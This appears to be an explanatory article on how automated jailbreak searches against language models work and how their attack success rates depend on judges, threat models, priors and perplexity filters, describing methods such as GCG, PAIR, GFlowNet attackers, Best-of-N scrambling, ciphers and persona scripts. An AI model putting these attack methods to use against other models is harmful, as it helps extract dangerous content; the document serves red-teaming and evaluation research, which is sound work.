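# How Automated Jailbreak Searches Decide Which Attackers a Safety Test Represents

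## Automated jailbreak searches and the attackers they assume

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for making weapons or help with fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks are stories or role-plays that people type into a chat window. Others are strings of characters that nobody would write, which a program assembles by trying thousands of variants.

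Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. People have long red teamed language models by hand, and Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AutoRedTeamer* that expert testers sometimes still beat programs at it. But manual testing is expensive and covers few cases, so developers and researchers also run attack searches, which automatically look for prompts that make a target model (the model under test) produce forbidden output.

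An attack search can find an example of a fault, and one good example proves that the fault exists, no matter who or what found it. The search can also produce a number that people use to call one model safer than another or to show that a new safeguard works, but that number is much harder to interpret than an example.

### How a test arrives at a success rate

A test begins with a list of harmful requests in plain words, which the target model would normally refuse. The search turns each request into one or more attack prompts and sends them to the target. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), has the judge compare the response with the original request rather than the attack prompt, because the search may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

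The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested requests for which the search obtains a response that the judge marks as harmful. Suppose a search tries ten prompts for each of 50 requests, and the judge marks 30 of the target's 500 responses as harmful. Those 30 responses come from only 12 requests, because some requests produced several. The ASR is therefore 12/50, or 24%, while the share of individual prompts that worked is 30/500, or 6%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the name invites confusion between these two figures, since the rate counts the goals an attacker reaches rather than the attacks that succeed.

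An attack's measured success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attack methods on 50 requests against three models and scored the results in three ways. One of the methods translates the request into a language for which models have seen little training text. A judge that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave this method an ASR of 96.0%. A language model that graded the same attack against written criteria gave it 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one target and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

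Other cases are harder to settle because a judge can be fairly accurate overall and still distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured failure rates are 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first and misses more real failures on the second.

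### Secure against whom

Even with a perfect judge, it would be unclear what sort of attacker the ASR describes. People who build safes have long faced the same problem. The US General Services Administration runs the programme that supplies federal agencies with cabinets for classified papers. Its purchasing guide, GSA (2026), rates the Class 5 cabinet at 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry, 30 man-minutes against covert entry and 10 man-minutes against forced entry. Surreptitious entry leaves no trace that a qualified inspector would find. Covert entry leaves traces that an inspector would find but an ordinary user would not. Forced entry leaves obvious damage.

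So the cabinet holds out for two and a half working days against a spy who must leave no trace, but only ten minutes against a burglar who doesn't mind leaving damage. The Class 6 cabinet has no forced-entry requirement. The agency still approves it for top-secret documents, presumably because guards and alarms are there to deal with forced entry.

In *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson argues that asking whether a device is secure makes no sense without adding "secure against whom and in what environment?" He borrows a classification of burglars that ranges from Derek, a 19-year-old addict looking for something to sell, up to Abdurrahman, who leads a dozen agents, most with military training, and has a government's technical support. Banks tend to design their physical defences against Bruno, a skilled art thief who ranks between the two. Anderson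 also warns that assumptions about attackers go out of date. The typical bank vault is certified to resist attack for ten minutes, but a fire department with a modern angle grinder can get through in two.

A threat model describes the attacker a test assumes. It has five parts, and the word "secure" means nothing until someone has specified all five.

| Part | Burglar at a filing cabinet | Attacker of a language model |
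|---|---|---|
| Goal | To read the papers, perhaps without leaving a mark | To get a usable answer to a harmful request |
| Knowledge | The make of the lock, the guards' rounds | Which model it is, which defences surround it |
| Access | An hour in the office, or a whole weekend | Text replies only, or the model's inner workings too |
| Budget | Tools, helpers, time | Number of attempts, computing power, skilled labour |
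| Permitted inputs | Lockpicks but no drill | Any string at all, or only text that resembles ordinary language |

An attacker's knowledge matters most when the target has a defence. An attacker who knows about the defence can design an attack against it, called an adaptive attack, which may succeed where a standard attack fails.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute anything from them. The other two levels describe black-box attackers. One sees the model's replies and the numerical scores behind them, and the other sees only the text of the replies, like an ordinary customer of a chat service.

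The number of attempts an attacker gets can outweigh every other factor in the success rate. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time, even though the attack itself is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a published comparison where one method had an ASR of 89% and its rival 31% on the same model. The first method could pick the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one.

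They also sent plain requests, with no attack method, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023. They sent each request fifty times with the randomness of the model's replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. This figure exaggerates the danger because many of the 160 requests were mild, as the same researchers show. It is still close to the 88% that an earlier evaluation, which used a different judge, reported for the best of its sophisticated attacks on that model.

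### Four families of search

Attack searches differ in how they get from one prompt to the next, which determines what they need from the target. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks first by whether the attacker can see inside the model. Xu and colleagues sort them into seven types by mechanism. Four broad families of automated search recur in this literature.

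Token-by-token optimisation edits a string that accompanies the request. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.) The program swaps tokens and keeps the swaps that make a compliant answer more probable. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs white-box access, while versions that swap tokens at random need only the probabilities of the target's output tokens. The string is usually gibberish with either method.

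In the second family, a language model called the attacker model rewrites the prompt in ordinary sentences, reads the target's reply and tries again. This approach needs only text from the target, so it works against any model with a public interface. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, one such method, PAIR, used only about 26 model calls per test case, whereas TAP, which explores many branches of rewrites at once, used more than 600.

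Evolutionary searches start from a pool of existing prompts, alter or recombine them, keep the variants that score best, and repeat. The access they need to the target model depends on how they score the variants. GPTFuzzer, which starts from ready-made jailbreak templates, needs only the target's text replies, while the genetic search AutoDAN needs the target's internal probabilities to rank its candidates.

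The fourth family uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The model proposes attacks, receives a reward based on how well they work, and has its parameters adjusted to improve later proposals. Training requires many scored replies from the target or a stand-in, but no access to the target's internals. *AutoPI* (2026) counts such attackers among the strongest recent ones. Its examples come from work on prompt injection, a related problem in which a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf.

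In most automated methods, a person fixes the strategy in advance and the program only varies the prompts. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) lets a program revise the attack procedure itself. On models not used during the revision, its average attack success rate was 17.0 percentage points higher than that of the strongest rival method. Some of the apparent safety measured by the rival methods would therefore have reflected only the limits of the strategies their designers had thought of.

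A method's name doesn't specify the attacker either, because most methods have settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the best single setting of an attack with all the tested settings combined, for two families of attack and three target models. The best setting's coverage was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the combined coverage.

### Perplexity

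GCG's gibberish would look nothing like PAIR's sentences in a log of user messages. A tester who cares only about attackers who write plausible text has to specify this under permitted inputs, using a measure of plausibility, usually perplexity.

A language model works by assigning a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. To score a text, one runs the model along it and notes the probability of each token that in fact came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it:

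perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

If each word in "The cat sat down" is one token, a model might give the four tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −2.303, −3.912, −2.303 and −0.693. They sum to −9.21 and average −2.303, so the perplexity is exp(2.303), or 10. This means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a random pick from ten equally likely options.

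Replacing "down" with a word that makes no sense there and has a probability of 0.00005 raises the perplexity from 10 to 100, even though only one word in four has changed. A different language model would assign different probabilities, which would change both texts' scores.

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) use this measure to restrict which prompts an attacker may send. They calculate perplexity with a very simple model that counts how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text. A prompt qualifies as a jailbreak only if its perplexity, measured over a sliding window of eight tokens, stays below 38,276. They chose this limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. The attacker is also limited to one message per conversation and cannot change the system prompt or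 write the first words of the model's reply.

### Two teams, one model

Two teams testing the same model can publish very different ASRs if one uses random token swaps and the other uses a rewriting model. Boreiko and colleagues ran both kinds of search on Meta's small Llama2-7b model before applying their perplexity rule. The random search, which also wraps each request in a fixed template, had an ASR of 82%, while PAIR, which uses a rewriting model, had 4%.

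Computing power does not explain the gap, since the random search also did best on that measure. Zhou and colleagues also found a wide gap on the newer and much larger Llama-3.1-70B, where five automated searches got rates from 18% to 82%.

Neither team necessarily made a mistake. The first team's attacker can read the probabilities behind the target's replies and will send strings that no one would say aloud. The second team's attacker sees only the replies, writes in sentences, and stops after a modest number of rewrites. Someone who reads only the second report will think the 4% describes the model alone, when it depends on both the model and that attacker. A test's implied adversary is the attacker it in fact represents, whether or not its report describes one. Readers need to know which attackers each team tested against before they can say which team has the better estimate of the model's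 safety.

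## What a prior is in an attack search

An attack search is more likely to try some prompts than others even before it has sent the target anything. A program that swaps tokens at random will produce gibberish almost at once, while a language model that rewrites requests in ordinary sentences will hardly ever produce any. This initial bias is the search's prior. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence, and here the evidence is the target's replies.

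A prior is a probability distribution over prompts. It gives every possible prompt x a nonnegative weight p₀(x) that does not depend on how the target responds, and the weights add up to 1. The search cannot find a prompt with zero weight, however well that prompt would have worked. For two prompts with nonzero weights, the ratio of the weights measures how strongly the search favors one over the other before it has learned anything about either.

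### Success minus a penalty

The prior is clearest in searches that train an attacker by reinforcement learning, because their designers write it into the objective. The attacker is a language model that produces prompt x with probability p(x). Let r(x) be the probability that the judge marks the target's reply to x as harmful.

If training rewarded success alone, the best possible attacker would write its single most successful prompt over and over. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that perfect exploration and a perfect reward would not prevent it. Designers therefore usually subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, an existing language model whose probabilities p_ref(x) define which prompts count as natural. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

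KL(p ‖ p_ref) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / p_ref(x) )

The sum runs over all prompts. It is zero when the attacker writes exactly as the reference model does, and it grows as the attacker shifts towards prompts that the reference model rarely writes. Training then looks for the distribution p that maximises

Σ p(x) · r(x) − λ · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where λ is a positive constant that sets the price of unnatural text.

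This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, one adds a term μ · (Σ p(x) − 1) to the objective and differentiates with respect to the probability of each prompt. At the maximum every derivative is zero:

r(x) − λ · ( ln( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) + 1 ) + μ = 0

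Solving for ln p(x) gives ln p_ref(x) + r(x)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every prompt. Taking exponentials gives the ideal attacker, p*:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp( r(x)/λ ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal attacker is the reference model with each prompt's probability multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with the prompt's success.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with p_ref as the prior and the exponential factor as the evidence. The analogy is a little loose because exp(r(x)/λ) is not the probability of observing anything, so *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls it a pseudo-likelihood. Physicists have long known the same expression as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language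 models largely rediscovered it.

### Three prompts and one constant

Suppose only three prompts exist for some harmful request. A polite pretext works 10% of the time. A persona script, which has the model play a character who ignores the rules, works 60% of the time. Adding a gibberish suffix to the request works 95% of the time. The reference model gives these prompts probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, in that order.

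At λ = 0.5 the exponential factors are exp(0.2), exp(1.2) and exp(1.9), or about 1.22, 3.32 and 6.69. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.10, 0.332 and 0.00067. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives each prompt's share of the ideal attacker's output. The table shows the same calculation for two smaller values of λ.

| Attacker | Polite pretext | Persona script | Gibberish suffix | Prompts that succeed |
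|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model itself | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 15% |
| λ = 0.5 | 77% | 23% | 0.05% | 22% |
| λ = 0.1 | 6% | 91% | 3% | 58% |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.02% | 48% | 52% | 78% |

The target, reference model and judge are the same in every row. Changing one tuning constant shifts the attacker from mostly asking politely to mostly using a persona script, and then to pasting in gibberish about half the time.

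*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image-generating models, gives a formula for where these switches happen. At the optimum, the odds between two samples are their odds under the reference model times exp(reward difference / λ). The reference model makes the persona script 999 times as likely as the gibberish, but the gibberish has a success rate 0.35 higher, so the two are equally likely when λ is 0.35/ln 999, or about 0.051. The polite pretext and the persona script are equally likely when λ is about 0.23, and neither value of λ corresponds to anything about real attackers.

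A headline success rate can hide the change. With ten independent tries at each request, the attackers at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.05 both succeed on practically every request, so their ASRs look the same. But if the developer then installs a filter that blocks the gibberish suffix, and no one retrains the attackers, the share of prompts that succeed falls from 58% to 55% at λ = 0.1 and from 78% to 29% at λ = 0.05.

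*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly define the distribution that training aims for. Naming the reference model is therefore not enough to identify the attacker. When the penalty is weak, the target distribution can itself be concentrated on a few outputs, so even flawless training would produce little variety.

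### Sampling in proportion to reward

Training may also miss the optimum in practice. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker with the KL penalty against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. The attacker wrote nearly the same prompt every time. The judge counted 98% of its prompts as successes on Gemma-2b-it, but on nine of ten other models, none worked.

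Lee and colleagues propose using a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead. This is a way of training a model to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to its reward, so that it keeps many good prompts rather than hunting for the best one. Their reward is

R(x) = exp( (1/β) · E[ ln s(x, y) ] ) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

Here s(x, y) is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, for the target's reply y to prompt x, and E is the average over replies. The constant β controls how steeply the reward rises with that score. At 0.1, the value in the paper's experiments, the score contributes a factor of about 0.35 if every reply scores 0.9, and about 0.001 if every reply scores 0.5.

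The other constant, γ, controls the strength of the prior. At γ = 2, the formula takes the square root of the prior probability, so a prompt that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model is at a disadvantage of only a thousand to one. At γ = 1, the value used in the paper, the prior applies at full strength. The formula then has the same form as p*, with the average logarithm of the judge's score in place of r and β in place of λ.

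The prior can easily outweigh every other part of the reward. Lee and colleagues list three prompts that all get nearly perfect scores from the judge. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of about −26, −83 and −88, which makes the first more than 10²⁶ times as likely as the last. An attacker that matched this reward would practically never write the other two, although both are grammatical sentences. Some of the gap may be due to length, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text.

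Their method also contains priors that do not appear in the formula. The attacker is GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and before the search begins they train it on 3,003 harmful prompts from two public collections. The reference model is apparently a frozen copy of this trained GPT-2, in which case "natural" means whatever GPT-2 tends to write after that training. After the GFlowNet stage, they keep only prompts with a judge's score above 0.7 and a log-probability above −100, and retrain the starting model on those.

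The full method found attacks that also worked on other models. The attacker trained against Gemma-2b-it succeeded with 85% of its prompts on that model and with 23% to 77% on the ten others. These rates are for one mixture of prompts, which depended partly on the starting collection, the two constants and the cut-off.

### Working backwards from the response

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, start from the other end. They choose a response y that the target should not give, and train a second model, the investigator, to write prompts that are likely to produce it. The naturalness term uses the target's own probabilities, which the paper writes as p_m. For a given response, the investigator's distribution p should maximise

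E[ ln p_m(y | x) ] + β₁ · H(p) + β₂ · E[ ln p_m(x) ]

The first term rewards prompts that make the response probable. H(p) is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, a measure of their variety, and the last term rewards fluent prompts. When both weights are 1, the optimum is Bayes' theorem:

p(x | y) ∝ p_m(x) · p_m(y | x)

This is a true posterior. If prompts reached the target in the proportions p_m(x), it would give the share of all occurrences of y that came from each prompt. The value of the objective would also be a lower bound on the logarithm of how often y occurs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "over the lazy dog", which a prompt can produce either by ordering the model to repeat those words or by giving the opening of the sentence, "The quick brown fox". The posterior includes both prompts, weighted by how likely each was to begin with, whereas a search that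 only maximised success might report whichever worked slightly better.

With other weights, the investigator's optimum changes to a distribution proportional to p_m(y | x)^(1/β₁) · p_m(x)^(β₂/β₁), so β₂/β₁ is the exponent on the prior, as 1/γ is in the GFlowNet reward. In an experiment on reproducing passages of web text, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. This raises the prior to the power of one sixth, so a prompt a million times rarer than another is penalized by only a factor of ten. The setting may well be good for finding varied prompts, but the results no longer show which prompts a given response would usually have come from.

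### Filters, seed pools and starting points

A filter is also a prior. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by 1 if a prompt is fluent enough and by 0 if it is not, so disfluent prompts get zero weight and the rest are weighted only by their success. Korbak and colleagues describe a variant for a chatbot that must never swear, in which clean sentences keep their original relative probabilities. Two filters that permit the same text can therefore encode different priors.

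Lowering λ can bring back a prompt with a very small weight, but no value of λ can bring back one that a filter has excluded, because zero times any factor is still zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference distribution gives every option some probability, so does the optimum under a KL penalty. Language models normally give every string of tokens some probability, so a low enough λ can bring back any string that works better than its rivals, as it did with the gibberish suffix.

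When a search starts from a pool of seed prompts, its results depend on how the program changes them. If the program can only exchange sentences between seeds, it will never produce a sentence that appears in none of them. A language model that rewrites the seeds freely could in principle produce any text, but after a handful of rewrites most of its prompts will probably still resemble the seeds.

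A prior affects a short search even if it only sets the starting point and no penalty or filter enforces it. In the three-prompt example, drawing prompts from the reference model would produce the gibberish suffix once in 10,000 draws on average, so a search that stopped after 1,000 draws would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of a starting point directly. For their jailbreak experiments, they trained the investigator on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, then optimised it against Llama-3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They worried that WildChat might contain jailbreaks written by people, which would give the investigator a head start, so they repeated the experiments with UltraChat, a wholly synthetic collection.

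With or without the change, the investigator succeeded on all 50 test requests on the model it had been optimised against. When the same prompts were sent to other models, the change lowered success from 98% to 88% on the larger Llama-3.3 70B and from 26% to 0% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Success also fell on OpenAI's GPT-4o. These figures are rough, since 26% of 50 requests is only 13 successes. The pattern makes sense because training had enough feedback from the small Llama model to make up for a worse start, but had none from Claude.

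Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, found a similar effect with Lee and colleagues' method and newer models. They removed near-duplicates from the original starting collection and added 600 manipulative prompts of their own. With everything else held constant, this raised the attacker's success rate in both English and Turkish. But success also depended heavily on the search itself. In a separate comparison, an attacker that had only studied its starting prompts succeeded in 8% of attempts, against 79% after the full search.

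### Whether to drop the anchor

A tester might prefer to search without a prior, since a prior can exclude many attacks. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) argues that tying an attacker to a general-purpose model hinders the discovery of new attacks, because that model has no information about which attacks are effective. The usual reply is that without this tie, the search learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

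Kwon and colleagues found evidence for both sides. They trained attackers with two versions of the GFlowNet method, changed only the prior, and counted the distinct successful attacks each attacker found.

| Prior | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Probability under the reference model | 14 | 20 |
| Filter on the whole prompt's probability | 65 | 78 |
| Filter on the prompt's least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

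With no prior, both attackers drifted into gibberish. The judge tended to give meaningless text random harmfulness scores of around 0.2 to 0.3, and the attackers learned to collect those scores instead of looking for real attacks. Using the reference model's probabilities as the prior prevented this, but the attackers then found less than a third as many attacks as with either filter. Yin and colleagues are right that a graded anchor holds a search back, but in this experiment a loose limit on strange text worked far better than no limit.

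The odds formula in *GARDO* shows why small errors by the judge can greatly distort the search when λ is small. Suppose a string of nonsense gets an undeserved score of 0.25 while an ordinary failed prompt gets 0. The error makes the nonsense 1.6 times as likely as it should be at λ = 0.5, and almost 150 times as likely at λ = 0.05.

Rewarding an attacker for staying close to natural text gives no protection when the judge is wrong about natural text. Lee and colleagues trained an attacker with a weaker judge, an older hate-speech classifier, while keeping the reference model in the reward. The attacker learned to write fluent, violent-sounding requests that the target refused. In the four examples they print, the weaker judge scored the exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, whereas Llama Guard, a model built to check conversations for harmful content, scored them at 0.02 or less.

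### A search aid, a limit or a population

Much of the disagreement over anchors comes from the fact that the same term in an objective can do three different jobs.

Kwon and colleagues use their fluency filter mainly as a search aid, to keep the attacker away from text that the judge misreads. This reason would hold even if every real attacker wrote gibberish. A search aid is good if it leads to more genuine attacks, and a tester can replace it with a better one without changing what the test measures. If the search finds nothing, however, the cause may be the aid rather than the target's defences.

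A prior can also be a constraint on the attacker, in which case it belongs in the threat model under permitted inputs. Lee and colleagues partly justify their naturalness term this way, arguing that simple filters can stop unnatural prompts. A result under such a constraint applies to a deployed system only if something stops the excluded prompts there. A graded penalty is also a rather odd constraint, because real filters usually either block a prompt or let it through, with no further penalty for unusual wording.

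The most demanding use of a prior is to model a population, where p_ref(x) is the share of prompt x among all the prompts a group of people sends. Each prompt's weight then has to be right, as well as the boundary between possible and impossible prompts. In the three-prompt example, 15% is the target's failure rate if people send the three prompts in the reference model's proportions. The 22%, 58% and 78% are failure rates for mixtures set by a tuning constant. To interpret one of them as a rate for real users, a tester would need separate evidence that users send that mixture.

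A prior can come to serve a different purpose without any change to the code. A designer might add a fluency term because training fails without it, and the write-up might then describe the resulting prompts as realistic. The experiments would be just as sound, but nobody would have checked whether people write like the reference model.

### When the choice washes out

If a tester only wants to know whether any prompt breaks the target, the prior eventually stops mattering, because an unlimited search will find such a prompt under any prior that gives every prompt some weight. In the three-prompt example, about 30,000 draws from the reference model give a 95% chance of drawing the gibberish suffix. The space of real prompts is vastly larger, so real searches stop long before this guarantee helps. They also never find prompts that a filter has excluded.

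Unlimited search does not remove the prior from p*. More queries to a target only make the estimate of r(x) more precise. They do not gradually overwhelm the prior, as more data do in ordinary Bayesian statistics, because λ sets how much weight success gets relative to the reference model. An attacker trained all the way to the optimum at λ = 0.5 would still write the polite pretext 77% of the time. Any average over its prompts, such as the share that succeed, would depend on the choice of λ.

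Reweighting can correct such an average when the search draws prompts from a distribution q but the tester wants the failure rate under another distribution p. Multiplying the result for each prompt x by p(x)/q(x) before averaging gives an unbiased estimate of that rate, provided that the tester can calculate both probabilities and that q gives nonzero probability to every prompt that could contribute to the failure rate under p. The search's prior then serves only to guide the search, and p alone determines which failure rate is being estimated.

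This correction can fail badly when the two distributions are far apart. Suppose a tester samples 1,000 prompts from the attacker at λ = 0.05 and reweights them to estimate the failure rate under the reference model. The true rate is 15%, and the polite pretext accounts for more than half of it, but this attacker produces that pretext only about once in 5,000 prompts. Most samples of 1,000 will not contain it and will give an estimate of around 6%.

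## What naturalness scores measure

Researchers call a prompt natural for at least four reasons. A language model may give it a high probability, a person may be able to read it, a user may be likely to type it, or an attacker may find it easy to produce. A naturalness score measures only the first property, but papers often treat it as evidence of the others. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attack methods in a table with a column for low perplexity. According to the paper, a tick in this column means the prompts contain no gibberish, which concerns whether people can read them.

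The shortcut works well enough at the extremes. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) defines naturalness as perplexity under GPT-2, which is about 99 for prompts by human experts and about 17,464 for prompts from a version of GCG. Any of the four properties would separate the experts' sentences from GCG's gibberish, but many real attacks have some of the properties and lack others.

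### Five hard cases

| Prompt | Likely under a language model | Readable | Likely to be typed | Easy to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with random capitals and scrambled letters | No | Yes, with some effort | No | Yes, with a short program |
| Request in a cipher | No | Only with the key | Rarely | Yes, with a short program |
| Request in a rare language | Depends on the model's training text | Yes, for its speakers | Yes, by its speakers | Yes, with a translation tool |
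| Long persona script | Yes per token, no as a whole | Yes | Rarely, but easy to paste | Hard to invent, easy to copy |
| Conversation made of ordinary messages | Yes, message by message | Yes | Each message, yes | Takes some planning |

The scrambled request comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). Their program randomly changes the capitalization and letters of a harmful request and sends variants until the target complies. With up to 10,000 variants per request, its attack success rate was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models in 2024. The changes are mild enough that a person can still understand the request.

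Such variants are among the easiest attacks to produce, although nobody would type thousands of them by hand and a language model assigns them very low probability. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a run against GPT-4o that tried up to 100 variants per request and succeeded on half of the requests. A tester who excludes high-perplexity prompts as unrealistic therefore excludes an attacker who needs very little skill or money.

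Ciphers raise the same problem, except that a human reader can't understand the request either. Hu and colleagues list two cipher methods and mark neither as low-perplexity. CipherChat had an ASR of only 6.5% on Claude 3.5, but Bijection, which teaches the target a made-up code, had 91.2%, higher than every low-perplexity method in the table except the paper's own.

A request in a rare language may be ordinary for the person who writes it, but its naturalness score depends mostly on how much text in that language the reference model was trained on.

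How often attackers send a long persona script depends on whether they have to invent it. Writing a good script may take days of trial and error, but once it is on a public forum, anyone can copy it in seconds, so people send it far more often than they would write it themselves.

Finally, an attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look innocent. Hu and colleagues mark both multi-turn methods in their table as having low perplexity. Revealing a request gradually need not look suspicious either, because ordinary users do it too. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) note in *Flipping the Dialogue* that people tend to reveal their purpose over several turns instead of stating it all at the start. A search limited to single messages, like the one by Kwon and colleagues, cannot represent this attacker, however natural its prompts are.

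### Total and average likelihood

The table gives two answers for the persona script because there are two common ways to combine the probabilities of a prompt's tokens. The total log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms, which equals the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that text. Perplexity uses the average of the logarithms instead, so it measures how surprising a typical token is.

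Take a 500-token persona script with a perplexity of 20 and a 15-token question with a perplexity of 50. Their total log-likelihoods are

script: −500 × ln 20 ≈ −1,498

question: −15 × ln 50 ≈ −59

A perplexity filter with a threshold of 30 accepts the script and rejects the question. A prior based on total likelihood favors the question, making it about 10⁶²⁵ times as likely as the script. Two methods that use the same reference model could therefore both be described as favoring natural prompts, even though one favors the script and the other favors the question.

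Both calculations are correct. Any particular 500-token text is extremely improbable because there are so many other texts of that length. But neither number measures how often people send the script, since a model's probability for a text does not rise every time someone pastes it into a chat.

Lee and colleagues train their attacker with an objective that includes a prompt's total score. Their three example prompts score about −83, −88 and −26 and contain 17, 16 and 10 words. Length explains only part of the gap. The third prompt averages −2.6 per word, and at that rate the first two would score −44 and −42. They score much lower because their wording is also odd. One of them mentions "the recipe of variation mixtures of THC", which is grammatical but not something many people would write. The third, "Develop a plan for disrupting the work of a pharmacy", is plainer.

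Length matters much more for the final cut-off of −100, which a text with a perplexity of 20 reaches after 33 tokens. A 500-token script could pass only if its perplexity were below 1.22, meaning the model could predict nearly every token. So the final attacker learns from prompts of a sentence or two, and a low ASR for it would be little evidence about attacks that use long persona scripts.

Averaging has its own problem, because the result depends on whether the average is taken over tokens or letters. Suppose a model treats "weather" as one token and gives it a probability of 0.001 in a sentence. The scrambled version "wtaeher" might break into four tokens with a probability of 0.0025 each. The perplexity per token is then 1,000 for the correct word and 400 for the scrambled one, so the scrambled word looks more natural. Averaging over the seven letters instead reverses the order, with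 a perplexity of 2.7 for the correct word and 31 for the scrambled one.

*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) therefore has good reason to measure perplexity per character as well as per token. Even a good score per character doesn't guarantee that a text makes sense. The paper's method finds prompts that are much closer to natural text than randomly generated ones, but one example includes the words "take parted money to the Pitavumium".

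### Users do not write like language models

The choice of reference model can matter as much as the formula. Naous and colleagues measured how well several models predict what real people type to chatbots, using a test set of users' messages from 17,943 WildChat conversations. The table gives the perplexity of these messages under three models, with and without a short summary of what the user wanted.

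| Reference model | Without the summary | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-Base, trained only to continue text | 98.29 | 48.13 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct, trained further as an assistant | 26.19 | 21.40 |
| UserLM-8b, the base model trained further to write users' messages | 5.60 | 4.33 |

Without the summary, the same messages' average score would fail a filter set at 30 if the filter used the base model, but pass if it used either of the others. UserLM-8b has an advantage on these messages because its training data came from the same collection, although from different users. On PRISM, a collection it was not trained on, its perplexity was 14.92, still well below the other two models' 40.25 and 89.98.

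A model may assign a high probability to text that no user would type. Many attack searches use an assistant model to write their prompts, and assistants learn to write clearly and completely. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reviews several studies in which such models, when told to play a user, wrote messages that were more predictable, cooperative and well structured than those of real people. Naous and colleagues measured the lexical variety of opening messages. Real users scored 94% and UserLM-8b scored almost the same, but GPT-4o playing a user scored 74%.

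This tidiness can change a test's result. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and mathematics problems when another assistant model played the user it was helping, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. These were not jailbreak tests, and messier wording might make a harmful request more or less likely to succeed. But the 17-point gap is a good reason not to assume that fluent prompts produce the same results as real ones.

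It isn't clear which model a tester should use instead, and the best model for scoring prompts may not be the best one for writing them. In one experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a base model playing a user behaved more like real people than its assistant version did. But in the table above, the base model was much worse than the assistant at predicting what people wrote. The experiment covered only one pair of models and one task, so the conflict may not mean much.

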